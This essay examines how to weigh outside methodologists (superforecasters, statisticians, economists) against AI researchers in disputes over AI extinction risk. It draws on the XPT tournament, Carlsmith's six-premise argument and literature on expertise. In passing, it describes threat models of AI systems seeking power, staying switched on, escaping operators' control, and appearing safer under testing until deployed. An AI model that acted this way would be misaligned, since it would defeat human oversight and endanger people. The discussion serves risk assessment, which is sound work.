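# How to weigh outside methodologists against domain experts in disputes over AI risk

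## Who disagrees about AI risk, and the terms needed to judge them

AI researchers and specialists in forecasting, statistics and economics disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and each side criticises the other's reasoning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and generalist forecasters estimated the probabilities of threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives to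 share good arguments, moved neither side much.

A legislator or funder who hears both numbers has to decide how much weight to give each. Neither number is a measurement, and the people who gave them claim different kinds of knowledge.

### The parties and what each claims to know

A domain expert is someone who has worked on the subject in dispute. On AI risk, that mainly means AI researchers, most of whom are machine-learning researchers. They build and study systems that learn from data, and claim to know how these systems work and what drives their progress. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*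 (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the 5% figure by noting that four different wordings of the question produced similar medians, with one at 10%. This answers the objection that the result depends on the wording, but not the objection that the wrong people answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited and declined after reading the questions. He thought the framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if many of the others shared his view, rewording the question for the participants would not reveal it.

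AI safety researchers study how AI systems could come to act against their makers' intentions, and how to prevent it. They claim to know how things could go wrong. Some of their estimates are far higher than the survey median. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects three from that year. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. Averaging these estimates would be misleading because their deadlines and conditions differ.

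An outside methodologist is skilled in a general method and applies it to a subject they have not worked in. The best-known examples are superforecasters, some of the generalists in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, who predicted unusually well, mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within a year or two. They claim to be good at gathering scattered evidence, resisting a favourite theory and estimating probabilities, and they claim that this skill carries over from one subject to the next, rather than that they know how a language model works.

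Statisticians claim to know what conclusions a set of data can support. Much argument about the pace of AI rests on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The graph shows the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines that graph as a statistical problem, which a person can do well without having an opinion on whether AI will cause human extinction.

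Economists claim to know about growth and trade-offs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly called p(doom), could go before a benevolent planner would refuse the faster growth that AI might bring. For the probability itself, the paper relies on rough guesses loosely based on what experts have said. Its economics is therefore relevant to deciding what to do about a given risk, but adds little to what we know about how large the risk is.

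Whether someone is an outsider or a domain expert depends on the question. An economist is an outsider on whether an AI system would resist being switched off, but a specialist on whether automation raises growth. Published surveys do not always define experts the same way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts economists as experts along with computer scientists and technologists. Readers should therefore check who is included when a survey reports the view of "the median expert".

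### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. That frequency is a base rate, and the similar drivers are the reference class. The insurer is taking the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. Taking the inside view means reasoning about how the case itself works, which here would involve the particular driver, car and road.

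Human extinction through AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all three in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), because none bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Tetlock is more hopeful about finding reference classes for unusual events. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, looked unprecedented in 2015, but it also belonged among failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI extinction has much less precedent than that. They are probably right, but the lack of precedent also weakens the inside view, because a long chain of reasoning about a machine nobody has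 built offers few chances to check it against events.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

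The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event happens, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the more confident forecast does worse, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.36 for the 60% forecast. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

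If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a good score does best to give the probability they believe.

That first term also shows that the score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. If the true chance of extinction were 0.38%, a forecaster who said 3%, about eight times too high, would lose only about 0.0007 on average. A forecaster who gave a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election when the true chance was 70% would lose 0.01, over fourteen times as much.

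### What makes a criticism informed

A criticism is informed, whatever the critic's job title, if the critic states the target argument in a form its defenders would accept, finds a real fault in it, and shows how that fault affects the conclusion.

In an invented case, a safety researcher argues that there is a 50% chance of AI systems able to run a company unaided by 2040, a 40% chance, given such systems, that one escapes its operators' control, and a 25% chance that an escape leads to extinction. Multiplying these gives a 5% risk. The 40% comes from a laboratory log of 20 trial runs with 8 escapes. A statistician who has never trained a model restates the argument, and the researcher agrees that the restatement is fair. The statistician then finds that the log records one of the escapes seven times. Without the duplicates, there are 2 escapes in 14 runs, or about 14%, and the estimated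 risk falls to 1.8%. This case meets all three conditions. The statistician has not shown that 1.8% is the true risk, since 14 laboratory runs are weak evidence about the world in 2040, but anyone who believed 5% because of this argument now has a reason to lower their estimate.

A second critic restates the same argument just as fairly and finds that the 50% should have been 48%, because the researcher rounded a survey result. The error is real, but before anyone corrects the log, it only moves the product from 5% to 4.8%, and no decision about AI depends on that difference. The researcher should fix the figure and thank the critic, and a reader should leave the estimate where it was. If the critic then claims that the case for AI risk rests on faulty numbers, that claim fails the third condition, even if the arithmetic is correct.

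Whether a criticism has an effect depends on which conclusion is in question. Hadshar and the institute report that when XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among several risks to humanity, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. A criticism that lowered a reader's estimate from 3% to 0.38% would change the estimate greatly, but the reader might still give AI the largest share.

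The same conditions apply to AI researchers when they criticise forecasters. For the objection that a superforecaster "just used a base rate" to count as informed criticism, the researcher has to say which reference class the forecaster chose and why, show that it misleads in this case, and work out what estimate a better one would give.

### Why neither side wins by default

Experts disagree about AI risk, partly along the line between those who study AI safety and those who do not, so trusting the experts does not settle the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants rated the statement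 that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Many participants knew little about the arguments they were rating. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about the harder methods of machine learning.

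Field reached only about ten safety researchers, most of them through a single fellowship programme. Roughly nine in ten survey recipients did not reply, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. The direction of the link between knowledge and worry is also unclear, since reading the safety literature may make people worried, or worried people may be the ones who read it.

The split appears in the XPT too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. That is almost a fiftyfold range, compared with an eightfold gap between the two groups' medians, so a reader who decides to trust the experts still has to choose among them.

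The other shortcut is to trust whoever has the best forecasting record. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, or at all if humanity goes extinct, so the record has to come from other questions, and skill on those has to carry over to long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a sign that it does, using the 38 of 172 XPT questions that now have known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations near zero between accuracy on those questions and views about long-run risk, meaning that the more accurate participants did not lean towards either camp.

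A much longer record would help less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would score better. That many are needed because the two answer different questions, and luck in the questions affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still more than two thousand times the 38. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to argue that forecasters could be overstating AI risk without anyone noticing. The Brier score also penalises a forecaster just as little for saying zero when the true probability is 1%.

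In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance rather than chance, and that a single percentage does not show how much of it is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those three faces. But they guarantee only 1/6, and the chance could be as high as 4/6 if all the unseen faces have stars. Much of your uncertainty is about what is on the faces, whereas with an ordinary die it is only about the roll.

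Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the best reply in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He argues that people who make AI policy already assume some level of risk, usually without stating it, and that a published number at least lets others see where they differ. Karger allows that both groups might be wrong, since the superforecasters may know too little about the subject and the experts may be biased towards seeing danger in it.

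The two groups give similar forecasts on some questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the institute's previous survey, in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI matched top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, the experts expected it around 2050 and the superforecasters around 2047. Whatever the reason the groups disagreed about extinction in 2022, superforecasters do not now generally expect AI to achieve little or do little harm.

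A reader weighing the two sides can first divide the risk claim into parts according to the knowledge each part needs, then test whether the critic understands the part under attack. Next, the reader can check what the track records cover and whether the criticism changes the conclusion. The reader can then find what the remaining disagreement depends on, and only after that combine the estimates.

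## Dividing a risk claim by the knowledge each part needs

An estimate of the risk from AI depends on what engineers will be able to build, what companies will choose to sell, how governments will react to accidents and what would count as a catastrophe. Nobody has worked on all of these, so there is no expert on the whole estimate, but there often is one on each part.

### Six premises and the fields they belong to

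Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides one such estimate into six premises. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what they would gain from power over people). He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability of the conclusion.

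Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters review each of the report's premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The table shows both sets of figures and the knowledge relevant to each premise.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | Machine learning, the cost of computing |
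| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | Economics, engineering |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Machine learning, especially AI safety |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Safety engineering, regulation, the record of past accidents |
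| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Security, politics, history |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Moral philosophy |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | |

Few of the premises can be judged with knowledge from a single field. AI researchers can say what it would take to build an APS system, but whether anyone could afford it also depends on the price of computing. Carlsmith took the 65% from earlier work at Open Philanthropy and from expert opinion rather than arguing for it in the report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to use their own. Someone certain that APS systems will exist by 2070 would raise the product of his probabilities from 5% to 8%.

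His main doubt about the incentives premise is technical. Collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any of them making plans or understanding power. An economist can estimate what companies would pay for, but judging whether the simpler design would do the job takes an engineer.

AI safety researchers know most about alignment difficulty. But that premise depends partly on how people behave, because fear of lawsuits or regulation might stop a company from using a system it did not fully trust. Past disasters offer some guide to the scale of high-impact failures. A trillion dollars, for example, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's main reasons for doubt are that smaller accidents would give warning and that companies would badly want to avoid such losses. Insurers and accident investigators, unlike most AI researchers, have studied how well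 such warnings and incentives work in other industries.

Disempowerment depends on how institutions respond once things have gone badly wrong. Carlsmith notes that the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, which suggests that societies can correct course, but he also notes that competition between AI developers could stop them from doing so. The last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is a value judgment. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future of their own might not count the loss of human power as one.

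Some premises divide further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates out the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test today's models for that knowledge, but they can't test whether humanity would recover from losing power.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% but didn't update the probabilities of the six premises, so a reader can't tell which field's evidence changed his mind. The original 5% was already uncertain, because the product ran from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for each premise.

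### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment listed as AI experts, reviewed the argument individually in September 2022. They then discussed it with one another and with other superforecasters who joined later. The 2023 figures are the medians of everyone's final forecasts that May.

For the three premises about the technology and the demand for it (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty), the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the other three, about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. An AI researcher who answers the superforecasters by explaining how capable AI will become, or how hard it is to control, is arguing about premises they rated as more likely than Carlsmith did.

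The largest gap, a factor of eight, is on disempowerment. On the last premise, Carlsmith gave 95% and the forecasters 40%. In his response to the reviews, he said he was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on this premise because it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections doesn't show that someone is a better judge of which futures are worth having. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his.

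The ten AI experts disagreed with one another despite their knowledge of AI. In the first round, one put the overall risk at 15% and another put it at zero.

### Whether multiplying understates the risk

When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small, an error that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. If six premises each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%. Someone reluctant to give extreme numbers who puts each premise at 85% will get 38%.

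People may also estimate the later premises without fully assuming the earlier ones. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, warnings and safeguards have failed, and further failures are more likely than they seem today. Someone who can't quite imagine that world will underestimate the probability of disempowerment. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives.

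Carlsmith accepts this last point and would add a percentage point or two for it. On the rest, he replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak check, because he already had the six figures in mind.

The superforecasters' answers are a better check. In the first round, the medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. In the final round, the overall estimate was higher than the product. Multiplying the medians of a group does not give the median of its members' products, so neither gap proves a bias. Some individual answers are more informative. One reviewer's six figures multiply to 0.4%, yet that person put the overall risk at 15%. Either the premises leave out most of what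 worried this reviewer or at least one figure is wrong, and it would be worth finding out which.

Another reviewer, from outside the superforecaster group, argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to go right, and put the risk above 77%. This reviewer also expected governments to respond incompetently, so restructuring the argument does not explain the whole difference between the estimates. Readers can use the premises to find where people disagree without accepting the product of their probabilities as the answer.

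### When experts leave their field

Most people who give a figure for every premise have studied only one or two of the fields involved. They risk becoming what Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) calls epistemic trespassers, experts who judge questions in another field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. For example, Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical studies did not bear this out.

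Pauling was clearly outside his field, but many questions belong to more than one. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Finding out what caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently from geology alone is trespassing, even though the question is partly geological. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are in this position have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they can offer a defence.

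He considers three things experts might say. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology, but showing that a field is worthless usually takes knowledge of it. The second is that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they need to explain why informed people are still arguing. The third is that their skills transfer, as superforecasters claim.

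Ballantyne answers that defence with experiments on learning. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People can also apply a skill where it is useless. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters of them gave a number. A forecaster who applies a base rate from a badly chosen reference class makes a similar mistake. And even when a skill does transfer, the person using it still lacks the other field's evidence, so a superforecaster still has to learn about AI.

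Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should either learn the other field or confine their confident opinions to narrower questions in their own. They can also work with people from the other field who will test their answers. He adds that an expert can claim "if another field shows this, then that follows" without trespassing. Carlsmith's premises have this form, so an economist who knows nothing about training a model can still estimate how many companies would buy APS systems if they existed.

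This advice is for people who know that they are trespassing. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) objects that an account of the problem should also cover people who do not acknowledge that they are trespassing. A reader choosing between experts needs such an account too, because an overconfident critic is unlikely to say that the subject is outside their field.

The philosopher Jamie Watson, who also works as a hospital ethicist, thinks that Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross between fields. In his view, experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that their own knowledge covers it. Medical specialties overlap, so if an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, the blood specialist in charge of the patient can reasonably overrule the advice on learning that the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive it. Similarly, an estate agent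 who has watched many sales go through can spot a mistake in a mortgage document without being a lender.

By this standard, a statistician is well inside the overlap when checking data on AI progress, but well outside it when predicting what an AI system would do. Watson grants that consulting experts from neighbouring fields helps little when a problem is so new that the experts themselves are unsure, as they were early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI takeover would be an even newer problem. Watson's argument therefore supports outsiders who check data and methods, but gives little support to anyone in any field who is confident about disempowerment.

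Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also hold that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but add that outsiders must know how and to whom to defer. By deferring, they mean taking very seriously the experts' opinions and the state of the debate between them. This condition suits disputes over AI, where a critic can be excellent at statistics without knowing which objections the field answered years ago.

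The economist Noah Smith raises a different complaint in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, which is that recognized experts may not deserve their authority over a subject. People often count as experts because other members of their group call them experts, and such a group can dominate a subject for decades without earning that position. Smith's examples are string theory, whose practitioners repeatedly promised tests that never came, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to real economies. Scholars in nearby fields exposed both, and Smith thinks it mattered that they did so in public. He also credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with being right about masks early in the pandemic, when health authorities were wrong.

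The outsider won in these cases and lost in Pauling's, but such examples don't show how often outsiders are right. Smith's more useful point is that a chemist can prove expertise by making a reaction work, while many fields have no such test. AI researchers can prove that they know how to build capable systems by building them, but people who study the risks from far more advanced systems have no comparable test of their predictions. Superforecasters have tournament records, but these don't give them special authority on the year 2100.

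### AI researchers outside their own field

An AI researcher who predicts how legislators will respond to an accident, or how fast AI will make the economy grow, is as far outside their expertise as a superforecaster who predicts how a model will behave. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make a similar point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey with the 5% median for extinction. They describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and warn that these researchers may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future.

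The answers support this warning. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and only the occupation question began with examples such as surgeons and lorry drivers, but such differences seem unlikely to justify a 69-year gap.

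The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Publishing AI research evidently does not give people a stable view of when such a milestone will arrive, which is a problem for the timelines premise, where one would expect their knowledge to help most.

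Respondents also answered questions about the systems themselves, which are closer to their work. They rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. This result bears on whether APS systems would seek power, and it deserves more weight than the same people's views on how society would cope, though they disagreed widely and were judging systems twenty years away.

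Specialists also tend to hear from people who agree with them. Carlsmith says that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues, and that this group is heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to adjust his estimates for this but found it difficult.

### Whether a part has any experts

Some questions may have no experts in any field. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied people with remarkable judgment, such as fire commanders. They set out to write about their disagreements and found few. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that this learning requires immediate and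 accurate feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman's early work in the Israeli army did not meet the conditions. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of being right.

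Methodologists can fail in the same way. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various studies. They relied on intuition, chose badly, and ignored rules they certainly knew. So a statistician's calculation about AI deserves more trust than the same statistician's hunch.

The two conditions are about intuition, but a person can also reach a sound conclusion by argument or calculation, without any practice at the question. When part of the risk claim fails the conditions, a reader should judge the reasons given for it and give little weight to who is speaking.

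Both AI researchers and generalists can become good at forecasting next year's scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI models. Developers publish scores when they release a model, so forecasters can work from a series of earlier scores and find out within months how wrong they were. Their past forecasts will show who is good at it. However, a new training method can break a trend, and scores stop rising once models solve nearly every problem. An excellent record on benchmarks shows skill that is relevant to timelines but to little else in the argument about AI risk.

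People who work with today's models are better placed to judge how those models behave. A researcher can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and see the effect the same day. A superforecaster who has never done this lacks that practice. But developers keep replacing their models, and lessons from one may not hold for the next. And if a model can detect when it is being tested, researchers may learn only how it behaves under test. Carlsmith discusses a similar danger, that a system might pretend to be safer than it is until people put it to use. Experts on current models therefore deserve the most weight on alignment difficulty, but that weight should shrink the more APS systems differ from the models they have studied.

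Extinction by 2100 meets neither condition. It has never happened, and nobody has had feedback on a forecast of it. No one can have learned to sense how likely it is, so neither the AI experts' 3% nor the superforecasters' 0.38% should get extra weight because of who gave it. Ballantyne's call for modesty applies to both groups and does not favour the lower number, because someone who becomes less sure that the risk is 0.38% may well raise their estimate.

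Dividing a claim about extinction helps only up to a point. Economists know something about incentives, and safety engineers know something about accidents. But nobody has seen how a society responds to AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and the superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most on disempowerment, at 5% and 40%. A reader choosing between those figures has to compare the reasons for them. The reader could start by asking whether AI could improve so fast that people would have no time to learn from its early failures, which Carlsmith himself calls a very open question.

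## Testing whether a critic knows the subject

Comparing the reasons behind two estimates works only if each side describes the other's reasons correctly. Forecasters and AI researchers may each criticize arguments or methods that the other group doesn't use, and someone who knows neither field could easily miss the mistake.

### Levels of specialist knowledge

In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans rank how well a person can know a specialised subject. Physics World's review of the book, *Spot the physicist*, sets out the levels. The lowest is "beer-mat expertise", which is enough for a pub quiz. Next come popular understanding, which people get from serious journalism and popular books, and primary-source knowledge, which they get from research papers. The two highest levels require time among specialists, because researchers never write down much of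 what they know. People with interactional expertise can discuss a field's work as its members do but can't do the work themselves, while people with contributory expertise can.

Someone who follows AI risk in a good newspaper has popular understanding, and someone who has worked through Carlsmith's report has primary-source knowledge of one argument. A journalist who has spent years talking with safety researchers may have interactional expertise. A researcher who runs experiments on how models behave has contributory expertise in that part of the subject.

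Reading papers without knowing the people behind them can mislead. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a 1996 paper on gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) in which the physicist Joe Weber claimed that signals he had recorded years earlier were linked to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize. None of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because they no longer found Weber credible. A forecaster who studies AI risk from papers alone could similarly spend weeks refuting a paper that safety researchers ignore.

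Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, give an example of what the next level adds. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the team didn't yet understand the noise in such large machines. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Someone who had only followed the explanation would probably have given up there. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full-size detector would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, although he expected that dealing with it would be hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

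Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. This is a risk for any intelligent generalist who has just read a well-written case for or against AI danger.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, adapted from a party game that Alan Turing also used as the basis for his test of machine intelligence. In their version, a judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to a real member and a pretender, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives and the reverse is rarely true.

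In the mid-2000s Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them by email. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

The rules made this easier by excluding mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious differences in style. Even so, Collins had needed nearly ten years among the physicists to reach that level. Participants in the XPT had four months, and AI was only one of their subjects.

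Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. The participants were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals from three sets of markers.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other specialties | Marked by two social scientists |
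|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The specialists clearly separated the people who knew the subject from those who didn't, and they put Collins with the first group. The social scientists gave everyone about the same mark. With so few markers the exact figures mean little, and the two physicists from other specialties disagreed with each other. But a layperson listening to a debate about AI risk is in about the same position as the social scientists, and should not expect to be able to tell from listening who knows the subject.

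Collins also learned from the test that his knowledge was out of date. One question was why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of shifting air, and concluded that the physicists had answered it wrong. His explanation had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. AI changes faster than detector design, so a critic who knew the field well in 2022 may now be making the same kind of mistake.

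### Whether general skill can replace fluency

The reviewer in Physics World objects that fluency is the wrong thing to value. The reviewer argues that a physicist from another specialty would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has experience with mathematics, instruments and data. Collins and Evans call skill carried over from another field "referred expertise", and the reviewer thinks they give it too little credit.

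The 2015 results count somewhat against the reviewer. Physicists who worked down the corridor from the specialists scored only two points more than social scientists, and physicists from elsewhere were poor at recognising good answers. But refereeing a paper also involves checking its calculations, and nobody had to do that to answer these questions or mark the answers. The reviewer is probably right about finding errors in a calculation, and Collins and Evans are probably right about judging whether the calculation addresses the question that matters.

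In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue that someone hired by specialists to solve equations or analyse a data set needs no knowledge of the field, because the specialists take responsibility for fitting the result into their work. They argue that people need interactional expertise in a field if they apply their own skill to its problems and combine the two kinds of knowledge themselves.

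A statistician can check without help whether a confidence interval in an AI paper follows from the data, but needs knowledge of AI to judge whether the test problems resemble real work. Even the statistician in the invented case, who found one escape listed seven times in a laboratory log, needed some help. The seven identical rows could be copies of one event or seven runs that ended in the same way, and only someone who knows how the laboratory keeps its log can say which. The laboratory would tell a statistician who worked there, but an outside critic has to ask, and a reader can look for signs that the critic did.

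AI researchers need the same help when they examine forecasting records. Calculating a Brier score takes a minute, but whether two forecasters' scores are comparable depends on which questions each answered and when.

The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) makes a more practical complaint, that a juror or voter cannot use the scale to work out which fields are relevant or how much interactional expertise is enough. In the lawsuits over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, for example, judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and the pooled analysis of earlier studies. Dividing a claim into premises helps identify the relevant fields. How much expertise is enough depends on the criticism, since a critic needs less to say that a sum is wrong than to say that a research programme is misguided.

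### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
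- signs of interests or biases
- track records

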